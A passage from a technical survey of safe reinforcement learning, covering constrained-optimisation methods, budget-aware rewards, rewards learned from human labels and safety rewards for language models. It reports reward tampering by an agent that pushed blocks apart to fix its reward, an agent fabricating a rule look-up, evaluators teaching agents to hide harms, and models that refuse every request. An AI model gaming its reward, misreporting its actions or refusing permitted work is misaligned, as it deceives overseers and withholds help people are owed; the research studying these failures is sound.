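CSPO kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks, but it wasn't always the best choice. On HalfCheetah, another running robot, it returned 2,008, while FOCOPS returned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for running and navigation tasks. Some of the gains are within the margin of error.

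The plain multiplier remains a strong method. Its cost exceeded the limit on four of the nine tasks but was at most 27 on eight of them. PID helped on Hopper but did badly on navigation, the kind of task where Stooke and colleagues had reported high returns. Poorly chosen controller settings may explain the difference.

A newer objection applies to every method in the table. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one policy has to learn both the task and safety, an update that improves one can undo progress on the other, however well the weight adapts. FAITH therefore trains the task policy on the task reward alone. A second network, the filter, changes each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted worst future harm below a threshold. On a Safety Gym car task, this agent had no violations, while every baseline had some, including one with learned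 multipliers. A simulated humanoid kept clear of protected areas in 99.95% of episodes and retained 97% of its unfiltered return.

The filter still needs a weight, because it trains on the size of its correction plus a penalty for predicted harm. Cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter reduced the car's share of safe episodes from 100% to 95%. But this weight doesn't have to balance harm against task reward, so the designer can set it high with less loss of task performance. Doubling the maximum penalty kept every episode safe and lowered the car's return from 19.2 to 17.9.

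### Adjusting the multiplier during use

The table of lava rounds shows why stopping at one policy can fail even when training as a whole meets the limit. One solution is to save the policies from a full cycle and pick one at random before each trip. This gives exactly the best mixture for the lava robot, but storing thousands of policies is impractical with large neural networks.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a single policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input. During training, the method samples many values of the multiplier, and the agent learns the best behaviour for each. Any standard algorithm can be used for this training. During use, the agent tracks how well it is meeting its requirements and updates the multiplier every T₀ steps by the same rule as before, so the multiplier reflects past shortfalls. In the monitoring task from the previous section, if the agent has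 neglected region R₁, the weight on R₁ rises until the agent goes there and stays for a while.

Their theorem has two parts. With probability one, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement. Its long-run task reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2 per step, where η is the multiplier's step size and B bounds how far any reward can be from its target. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss is at most 0.005. The theorem assumes that:

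- some policy meets every requirement with room to spare;
- the rewards are bounded;
- the average over each period of T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average;
- the agent has learned the best behaviour for every multiplier it meets.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Continuing ordinary multiplier training during use would also work on average, but more slowly, because the policy has to relearn its behaviour after each switch. In the small monitoring task, the multiplier crossed its switching point about 8,000 rounds before the policy switched.

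The guarantee covers long-run averages, so it doesn't limit the harm in the first week. The agent also needs to measure its cost after deployment. The lava robot would have to detect its own falls, and it would become more careful only after too many of them. If the cost comes from information that only a simulator has, the method can't run in the real world.

### What strict safety does to exploration

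In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) expand on the warning in the Mila abstract mentioned earlier that early penalties can deter exploration. They tested this on four versions of the island from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with a penalty for entering the water. After falling in a few times, the agent expected low returns almost everywhere and ended up stepping back and forth near its starting point. An agent that also received its distance to the nearest water learned which places were dangerous, kept exploring the others and reached the goal.

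They then varied how strict the training was on two harder tasks, a robot hand turning a pen and a running robot. They raised the starting multiplier for one method and tightened the limit for CPO. With stricter settings, every agent had fewer failures during training but worse final performance.

Their remedy is a network that learns from the agent's past experience to predict how many steps away the next unsafe state is, and the agent receives this prediction with its other observations. The table shows results on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode, or 1 per 100 steps. The costs are averages over all of training.

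| Method | PointGoal: return | Cost per 100 steps | PointButton: return | Cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 1.64 |
| CPO with prediction | 11.63 | 1.49 | 2.21 | 1.53 |
| PID multiplier | 2.96 | 1.09 | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| PID multiplier with prediction | 7.31 | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.08 |

The PID method stayed much closer to the limit than CPO but learned less. This may be because caution limits exploration, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Adding the prediction raised the return of both without raising the cost.

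The prediction helped more when the agent worked from images. On PointGoal, replacing lidar with a colour camera reduced CPO's return from 6.45 to 2.54 and raised its cost from 1.61 to 2.0 per 100 steps. Adding the prediction raised the camera agent's return to 8.13 and lowered its cost to 1.7. But the prediction covers only a limited number of steps ahead. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in danger. The start would look safe, although the agent could no longer turn back.

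## Rewards that depend on the safety budget, and ending episodes early

A limit on average cost per episode is *risk-neutral* because it ignores how the cost varies between episodes. If the limit is 25, an agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode is acceptable, and so is one that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. A *risk-sensitive* limit also takes this variation into account. It might restrict how often an episode exceeds the budget, or by how much.

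*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can, at each step, either stop or continue and collect 1. Its total should be as high as possible but no higher than 1, so it should continue once and then stop. But if the limit applies only to the average, and the agent can't observe whether it has already continued, the best policy is to continue with probability 1/(1 + γ) at every step, or about 53% when γ is 0.9. The average discounted total is then exactly 1, but the agent collects nothing in 47% of episodes, collects exactly 1 in 25%, and exceeds the limit in 28%.

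Averages can hide bad episodes even when the environment involves no chance. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum. Agents trained with CPO or a learned multiplier met the limit on average, but they prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their episodes resembled those of an agent with no limit.

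### Putting the budget in the observation

To keep each episode within a budget, an agent needs to know how much of the budget it has used. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) describes a task with ten steps, a budget of 5 and two states, one of which has a cost of 1 per step. The best agent stays in the costly state for five steps and then leaves. If it observes only its current state, it can't distinguish the fifth step from the first, so it has to guess when to leave.

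Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the agent's observation. It starts at the full budget b, and each step subtracts that step's cost:

$$z_0=b,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t.$$

Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there. The reward function can therefore check the limit at every step without a record of the whole episode.

When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the double-pendulum agent's observation but kept the rest of their method, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. On a simpler pendulum task, removing z did little harm. Episodes in that task started from nearly the same position, so the agent used its budget in a similar pattern each time.

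As with a multiplier that the agent adjusts during use, this works only if the agent can measure its own costs after deployment.

A method can also use the remaining budget without changing the reward. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) keeps the reward and cost functions unchanged and computes the states in which the agent can still stay within each possible budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget and the number of steps left into a cap on the cost of the next action. For example, if a budget of 10 remains for 100 steps, an even split would allow a cost of 0.1 per step.

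### What the reward does when the budget runs out

Let C_t be the cost spent before step t, so that C_{t+1} = C_t + c_t. Sauté RL replaces the task reward with a flat penalty n once the budget is gone:

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } C_{t+1}\le b\\ -n & \text{if } C_{t+1}>b.\end{cases}$$

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, keep the task reward and subtract a penalty that grows with the cost:

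$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } C_{t+1}\le b\\ r_t-\lambda\, C_{t+1}/\gamma^t & \text{if } C_t\le b<C_{t+1}\\ r_t-\lambda\, c_t/\gamma^t & \text{if } C_t>b.\end{cases}$$

On the step that exceeds the budget, the reward function penalizes the agent for all the cost accumulated so far. After that, it penalizes each new cost as it arises. Dividing the penalty by γᵗ cancels the discounting, so the return of an episode that exceeds the budget falls by λ times its total cost, regardless of when the costs arose. A second version penalizes only the excess over b.

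Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a potential function of the accumulated violation x. A step that costs more than the permitted average raises x, and a cheaper step lowers it. The reward is

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\Phi(x_t)-\Phi(x_{t+1}),\qquad \Phi(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\le 0\\ \Lambda x^2/(2W) & \text{if } 0<x\le W\\ \Lambda(x-W/2) & \text{if } x>W.\end{cases}$$

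As in potential-based shaping, the potentials cancel from step to step and leave −Φ(x) for the final x, and here this leftover term is the penalty.

The table shows the total penalty for an episode with a budget of 25, where n, λ and Λ are 1 and W is 10. It assumes that whenever the agent exceeds the budget, it stays over it for 100 steps.

| Total cost | Sauté RL | Jiang: whole cost | Jiang: excess only | Bounded potential |
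|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 100, and no task reward | 26 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 100, and no task reward | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 100, and no task reward | 50 | 25 | 20 |

Once an agent has used up its safety budget, Sauté RL gives it a reward of −n whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit further harm. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite n, an optimal policy stays within budget with probability one, provided that some policy can. In practice, training needs a finite n. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but the number rose again at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

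Jiang and colleagues' first formula also jumps at the limit, but then rises with the cost. The jump can limit how often the agent exceeds the budget. Suppose the best return is 30 without a limit and 20 for a policy that never exceeds the budget. The best policy under the formula must score at least 20, so its expected penalty is at most 10. With λ = 8, every overrun adds a penalty of at least 8 × 25 = 200, so at most 10/200 = 5% of episodes can go over. The excess-only version has no jump, so a small overrun adds only a small penalty. The same argument limits the average excess to 10/8 = 1.25 but doesn't limit the number of overruns.

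The bounded potential is the smoothest of the three. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to Λ, so no single step can produce a huge penalty. But it is designed to meet a long-run average, so careful steps can still offset harmful ones. Yu and colleagues prove that both the total violation and the reward lost during learning grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps T, the best possible rate. The proof covers small environments with known rewards and costs. The computation grows with T^{5/2} multiplied by the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For a million steps, T^{5/2} alone is 10¹⁵.

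In Sootla and colleagues' pendulum swing-up tests, three standard algorithms with the Sauté reward stayed within budget in every test episode, while multiplier methods and CPO sometimes exceeded it. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes went over budget. Most Sauté episodes there earned about as much reward as episodes with a multiplier method, but in a few the agent gave up the task to stay safe, which lowered the average. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

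### Utility-constrained policies

Moghimi and Ávila Pires leave the reward unchanged and apply the limit to the excess. If C is an episode's total cost and b its budget, they require

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-b,\,0)\right]\le 0.$$

The excess is never negative, so its average is zero only if no episode goes over budget. Requiring a zero average is therefore formally as strict as Sauté RL, but the training signal depends on how large the excess is.

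Their agent, UCP, learns as follows:

1. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and the agent observes how much of it remains.
2. A critic predicts a range of possible future costs for each action, not just their average.
3. The agent subtracts the remaining budget from each prediction, counts negative results as zero and averages them to get the expected excess.
4. The policy maximises expected return minus a multiplier times the expected excess. Each budget has its own multiplier, which rises when the measured excess is above a small tolerance and falls otherwise.

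Suppose 12 units of budget remain. One action leads to a future cost of 40 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and another always leads to a cost of 11. Under a limit on average cost, the first action is preferable because its average is 10. But it exceeds the remaining budget by 28 a quarter of the time, so its expected excess is 7. The second action's expected excess is zero, so it is preferable under UCP. The tolerance in step 4 lets the multiplier come down again, which a strict limit of zero would prevent.

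Since the budget is an input, the designer can set it after training and see how much extra return each increase brings. A version with separate budgets for different harms gives finer control. In a car task with hazards and vases, setting all three budgets to 15 gave a return of 14.15 with a total cost of 12.45. The single-budget agent had a return of 12.5 with a cost of 17.2.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested UCP on Safety Gymnasium with the usual cost limit of 25. UCP matched or beat every baseline on six velocity tasks and beat them all by a large margin on sixteen navigation tasks. On the velocity tasks, they picked the best of four budgets after training, among those that kept the average cost below 25. This gave UCP some advantage, though the choice of budget made little difference on most of these tasks.

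On CarGoal1, one of the navigation tasks, UCP achieved a return of 33.3 at an average cost of 11.0. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that the best earlier returns within the limit were 29.08 for a method that learns a model of the environment and 22.09 for one that doesn't. The 22.09 figure is out of date if CSPO's return of 27.11 in the previous section is for the same version of the task. The next table compares UCP with four variants at a budget of 25.

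| What the limit covers | Budget in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost when over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (UCP) | Varied | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average | Varied | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average, budget not observed | Fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

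The last row is an ordinary multiplier method built from the same components. It beats the earlier record of 29.08 by more than UCP does, and its average cost is also below 25. The risk-sensitive limit therefore can't explain the higher return on this task. More likely causes are the underlying algorithm, the critic that predicts a range of outcomes, and careful tuning. With the limit on excess, far fewer episodes go over budget, and those that do go over by less. UCP's return is 3.4 points lower than the last row's, but its overrun rate is 9.4% rather than 29.2%.

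A rate of 9.4% is still far from the formal requirement of zero. Training for one fixed budget lowers it to 0.7%, but the designer then has to retrain the agent to change the budget.

### Ending the episode

Another approach is to stop the agent from earning anything more after a violation. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, end the episode as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and give the agent a fixed final reward. They prove that if this reward is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the original problem with a cost limit, at least in deterministic environments. Setting the final reward low enough matters most when ordinary steps have negative rewards, as they did for the lava robot that fell to escape its step penalty.

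Ending episodes early saves training time, because the agent doesn't have to learn how to behave in states it should never enter. But it also keeps an untrained agent from seeing much of its environment. In a maze with lines of lava, a random agent whose episodes ended at the lava rarely got far from its starting point. Sun and colleagues add a network that summarises recent experience, to help the policy apply what it has learned in unfamiliar places.

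Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, soften the rule for a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on joint torques, speeds, contacts and style of movement. Each violation ends the stream of future rewards with some probability, although the simulation itself carries on. If v_i is the size of the violation of limit i, that probability is

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}}\right),$$

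where v_i^max is a running average of the largest recent violations, and p_i is the highest probability the designer allows for that limit. In practice, the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. With p_i = 0.25, a violation half as large as v_i^max gives δ = 0.125. Ten such steps in a row leave the agent with 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%, of its later rewards. It can still earn something by recovering, and smaller violations cost less, so the agent learns which way to move.

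On flat ground in simulation, this robot earned a total reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A robot trained with a penalty method earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8% of the time. An agent that lost all future reward at any violation earned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues also ran their method on a real robot, which walked up stairs, crossed a steep slope and climbed onto a high platform.

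In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) distinguish *soft* limits, for which p_i rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, from *hard* limits, for which it is 1. They point out that a soft limit is not a guarantee, since the agent will keep breaking it slightly if the extra task reward outweighs the loss, and that several violations at once are penalized no more than the worst of them alone. They add that any violation of a hard limit ends all later reward, but by the formula this is certain only for violations at least as large as v_i^max. For example, if a foot exceeds its impact limit by half of v_i^max, the rewards end with probability one half.

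### When breaking a limit cancels a penalty

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions under lunar gravity. They found that termination weakens ordinary penalties, such as those designers often subtract from the reward for using power or moving jerkily. A violation multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, which shrinks these penalties too. Power use rises with joint torque and speed, which the limits also cover, so the power penalty tends to be weakest when the robot is straining its motors.

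Their remedy is to make every term of the reward zero or positive. They replace the subtracted power use ψ with a bonus that shrinks as power use grows, such as e^{−ψ}. The table gives the reward for a step with task reward 1 and power use 1.5, when the robot stays within its limits and when it breaks one with δ = 0.5.

| Power term | Limit kept | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.50 | 0.5 × (−0.50) = **−0.25** |
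| Bonus of e^{−1.5} ≈ 0.22 | 1 + 0.22 = **1.22** | 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61 |

With the penalty, the robot does better by breaking the limit. With the bonus, breaking it halves the reward.

The remedy works because the total can no longer be negative. A designer could instead keep the penalty and add a constant large enough to make every step's reward positive. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards in their original method. Neither fix restores the full incentive to save power during a violation, because the difference between a large bonus and a small one shrinks by the same factor, 1 − δ, as the penalty did.

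The trained robot reached its targets with average errors of 3.22 cm and 6.83°. It never broke a hard limit, and it spent up to ten times less time breaking soft ones than a robot trained without limits.

### Multiplying reward by the chance of staying safe

A reward can also shrink before any violation happens. Mhamed and Gu train a critic to estimate the probability q that the agent will stay within its budget after a given action, and multiply the task reward by q. Riskier actions therefore earn less of the task reward, and an action that is certain to exceed the budget earns none.

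A large reward can still outweigh the risk, as it can with the "safe reward" in the first section. In one of Mhamed and Gu's examples, an action breaks the limit half of the time but still looks much better than the safe alternative. Rewards of 200 for the risky action and 20 for the safe one would fit their figures, since halving 200 still leaves 100. Mhamed and Gu therefore raise q to a power k. With k = 4, the risky action is worth 200 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5, which is less than the safe action's 20. As k grows without limit, only actions with no risk earn anything, so a robot with no safe route across the lava would have no reason to cross.

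This method also needs non-negative rewards, because multiplying a loss by a small q makes a dangerous action look better. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use a separate formula for losses. If Q is the estimated risk of failure, with later failures discounted, and λ is a weight, they use

$$\tilde r=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda Q)\,r & \text{if } r\ge 0\\ \lambda Q\, r & \text{if } r<0.\end{cases}$$

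The method also gives a large fixed penalty for entering an unsafe state. Losses now grow with risk, as they should, but they disappear when the risk is zero, so a loss of 0.05 per step would no longer encourage a robot to hurry in a safe place. Across seven simulated robot tasks, the method had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with similar or higher returns.

### A backup policy that counts as failure

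All of these rewards still let the agent carry out a dangerous action and learn from the result. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a backup policy to prevent this. If the agent proposes an action that looks too risky compared with the backup policy's choice, the backup policy takes control. The training data then record that the agent's episode ended with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent learns to avoid triggering the backup policy. The backup policy has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task, and the agent runs without it after training.

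Suppose training finds a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible under these modified rewards. Wagener and colleagues prove that its risk is then at most the backup policy's risk plus ε. They also prove that its return falls short of any other policy's by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P+\varepsilon,$$

where P is the probability that the other policy would have triggered a rescue. With γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, and P = 1% adds at most 2 to the shortfall. The safety guarantee is much more demanding. A policy that falls short by just 1 point out of 100 has ε = 1, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound then rules nothing out. The method did better in simulated robot tasks, where it had only a small fraction of the unsafe training episodes of standard safe-learning methods and learned policies with competitive returns.

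## Rewards learned from human judgements, and rewards for language models

The costs in the previous sections came from rules that a program can check, such as whether a robot has touched a hazard, but many harms have no such rule. In driving, a designer can easily reward a short journey time, but would struggle to write a formula that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. People can still recognise these manoeuvres, so a designer can collect their judgements and train a network to predict them. The network then serves as the reward or cost function.

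### Learning a cost from labelled episodes

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that the designer knows the task reward and the safety limit but not the cost function. An evaluator watches an episode divided into segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The method, RLSF, then has to infer which steps in those segments were unsafe.

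One could treat the probability that a segment is safe as the product of the probabilities for its steps. But with 1,000 steps at 99% each, the product is about 0.00004, and products this small make training unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains a network to classify single steps. With enough data, the network's estimate for taking action a in state s approaches

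$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where the two counts are how often that step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if the estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise.

An unsafe step occurs only in unsafe segments, so its learned cost is always 1. But a harmless step can also get a cost of 1. Suppose a robot passes through a doorway to a lava field in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones. The estimate is 30/80 = 0.375, so the doorway counts as unsafe. These errors can only overstate the cost, so an agent that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. This guarantee requires correct labels for every state, but a real network has to predict the labels of states that nobody has labelled.

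Shorter segments reduce the overstatement, and one-step segments remove it, but shortening segments requires far more labelling. Long segments also fail when the agent is nearly always unsafe. In simulated driving, an evaluator would have marked every long segment from an untrained policy unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used single steps there.

The table compares RLSF with an ordinary multiplier method that knows the true cost. The safety figures are the average cost per episode in the first two rows and the share of steps that broke the rule in the others.

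| Task | Unit labelled | Known cost: return | Safety | Learned cost: return | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (limit 40) | Step | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
| CarPush (limit 35) | Step | 3.1 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 27.7 |
| Walker (speed limit) | Episode | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% |
| CarCircle (position limit) | Episode | 14.3 | 0.84% | 9.4 | 0.54% |

The comparison is biased against RLSF because the known-cost figures come from the best run, while the RLSF figures are averages over six runs. In CarCircle, the RLSF agent was too cautious, as the doorway example would suggest. Raising the safety limit by a constant improved the return, but the guarantee fails if the constant is larger than the overstatement, and nobody knows the size of the overstatement in advance.

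RLSF sends an episode for labelling only if it contains enough unfamiliar states, so labelling becomes less frequent as training goes on. In one comparison, it needed about 1,950 episodes. A cost function learned on one robot can also be used to train another. With the cost function learned on the simple point robot, the four-legged Doggo reached a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with a return of 1.45 at a cost of 40.9 when trained with the true cost function.

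All of these labels came from a script with access to the true cost. Real evaluators make mistakes, and those who see only part of what happened can teach an agent to hide the rest, as discussed earlier.

### When no single step is unsafe

Some rules depend on behaviour over time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) limit a simulated walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps. Whether a fast step is acceptable depends on the speed of the steps before it, so a network that receives only the current step can't learn the rule.

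Their network reads the episode in order and keeps a running summary of it. At each step t it outputs p_t, the probability that this step is safe given the summary, and the episode's score is

$$\log P(\text{safe})=\sum_t \log p_t.$$

If each of 100 steps has a 0.999 probability of being safe, the whole episode is safe with probability 0.90. If one step's probability drops to 0.01, the episode's probability falls below 0.01. The network can therefore fit an unsafe label by lowering the probability of a few steps, and the log-probabilities serve as a safety reward for each step. However, the label constrains only their total, so the steps given low probabilities may not be the ones a person would pick as unsafe.

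This is the same product that RLSF avoids as unstable. Low and Kumar trained a network on it successfully, using about 400,000 episodes per task and additional labels for shorter pieces of those episodes. The network classified 97–99% of cases correctly. The shorter pieces may have kept the products manageable.

The agent had to keep at least 90% of its episodes safe. Low and Kumar enforced a stricter condition, that the average of log P(safe) be at least log 0.9, or about −0.105. Suppose the network gives 95% of episodes a 100% chance of being safe and the rest a 1% chance. The average probability is about 95%, which meets the target, but the average logarithm is 0.05 × (−4.6) = −0.23, which is below −0.105. Agents trained with the stricter condition reached the target as judged by the true rule, while those trained on the plain average missed it on every task.

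The agent also needs the summary, for the same reason an agent with a budget needs to know how much is left. Agents without the summary did worse on three of the tasks.

The training episodes came from an agent with no safety limit, and a script labelled them. People couldn't reasonably label 400,000 episodes, and collecting examples of harm on a real robot would require causing harm.

### Asking about things that have not happened

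A designer can instead ask people about imaginary episodes. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), a method called ReQueST first trains a network to predict what the agent would observe after each action. It uses this learned simulator to compose episodes, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several reward models then learn from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The method looks for four kinds of episode:

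- episodes on which the reward models disagree;
- episodes with the highest predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking before anyone deploys the agent;
- episodes with the lowest predicted reward, which show the user what the models consider dangerous;
- episodes unlike any that the user has labelled.

In a navigation test, the agent trained near its goal, then started from the opposite corner, close to a trap. Reward models trained on real behaviour had no examples of the trap in their training data, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Reddy and colleagues designed this task to show ReQueST's advantage, and they used a simulated user.

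How realistic the imaginary episodes should be depends on the task. In the navigation test, ReQueST had to be able to generate episodes that the agent couldn't have produced from its starting corner. In a car-racing game, episodes that followed the learned simulator closely worked best. Unrealistic images can also be hard for a person to judge.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST at DeepMind with paid contractors in place of the simulated user. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena through a camera and has to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to provide data for the learned simulator. Giving feedback to train the reward took only another 10 hours. Contractors watched short imaginary clips and drew a curve between −1 and 1 for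 each, which rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped below zero near the edge.

A standard agent that received the true reward learned to eat all three apples, but it fell at least 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The ReQueST agent ate two on average and had 3 to 20 times fewer falls. Every fall during its training was a contractor's mistake. When Rahtz and colleagues raised the standard agent's penalty for falling from 1 to 5 or 10, it failed to learn the task.

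The learned reward rose as the agent approached the nearest visible apple, so the best policy was to walk up to an apple and stand there. To correct this, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward fell from at least 0.7 to at most 0.1 within 15 steps, which normally means that the agent has eaten the apple. However, an agent might also trigger the bonus by quickly turning away from the apple.

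A second arena tested reward tampering. The standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks that it could push. It pushed them apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Its reward came from the learned model, and the contractors had given low scores to clips in which the agent came close to a block.

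The method needs people who can recognise danger and explore safely. Safe exploration is a problem for helicopter flight. It also helps if danger has visible warning signs. There are none when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because the situation goes from safe to unsafe in an instant.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

For a language model, the observation is a transcript containing the user's request, the model's response and any use of tools. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, training may favour helpfulness, according to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024).

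*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains separate models for helpfulness and harm. People compare responses for helpfulness, and these comparisons train a reward model. People also compare responses for harmfulness and mark each one as safe or unsafe, and these judgements train a cost model. The cost model learns to give unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. Under the standard formula for comparisons, a cost of 2 means a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, that people would call the response unsafe. Training then maximises the reward subject to a limit on the average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier.

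Safe RLHF's limit applies to an average, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet this limit.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI used a language model to check a response against a list of simple propositions, such as whether it apologises, insults the user or mentions a safety policy. The score depends on whether the situation calls for a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. A question about suicide, for instance, calls for a soft refusal, which should be sympathetic. Insults and threats are unacceptable in either kind of refusal, and references to the safety policy are undesirable in all three kinds of response. A designer who wants different refusals can edit the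 list instead of collecting new comparisons.

More recent rewards often combine rules with a model's judgement. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, train a counselling agent on a weighted sum of three terms. A language model judges whether the simulated client improves, and rules check whether the chosen strategy suits the client's problem and level of risk. If the client is at high risk, for example because of suicidal thoughts, the reward penalises any strategy outside an approved set. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that this guarantees safety.

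### Refusing everything

A language model that refuses every request is like the lava robot that stops at once. It does no harm and no work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, designed a reward that tries to prevent this. Their model can look up safety rules with a tool when a request seems doubtful. It trains on harmful prompts and on *sensitive* ones, which only sound harmful, such as a question about how to beat one's wife at checkers. The reward is

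$$R=P_h\,P_f\,(R_s+R_c-P_r).$$

R_s, the safety score, is 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt and 0.5 for a safe response to a sensitive one. R_c is 1 if the model answers a sensitive prompt instead of refusing. P_r is 0.4 for each faulty look-up. P_h is 0 if the response reports a look-up of the rules that the model didn't make, and 1 otherwise. P_f is a similar factor for badly formatted responses.

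| Prompt | Response | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe answer | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive | Safe answer | 0.5 + 1 | 1.5 |
| Sensitive | Refusal | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 |
| Sensitive | Safe answer after one faulty look-up | 0.5 + 1 − 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Sensitive | Safe answer with an invented look-up | 0 × (0.5 + 1) | 0 |

The training set has 923 harmful prompts and 2,500 sensitive ones. The next table gives the average reward for three simple policies, with and without the compliance score.

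| Policy | Safety score only | Safety and compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Answer everything | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| Refuse only harmful prompts | 0.77 | 1.50 |

A model that refuses every prompt does as well as an ideal one on the safety score alone. With the compliance score, it does worse than a model that never refuses, because most of the prompts are harmless.

The points also imply how heavily each kind of mistake counts. If a prompt is harmful with probability p, refusing earns 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) on average and answering earns 1.5(1 − p), so refusing is better when p is above 40%. To lower that threshold to 10%, a designer could apparently raise the reward for refusing a harmful prompt from 1.5 points to 9.

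This would have little effect because the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Wang and colleagues use a version of *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses to a harmful prompt receive 1.5 and four receive 0, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the first four received 9. A designer who wants a more cautious model would have to change something else, such as the share of harmful prompts.

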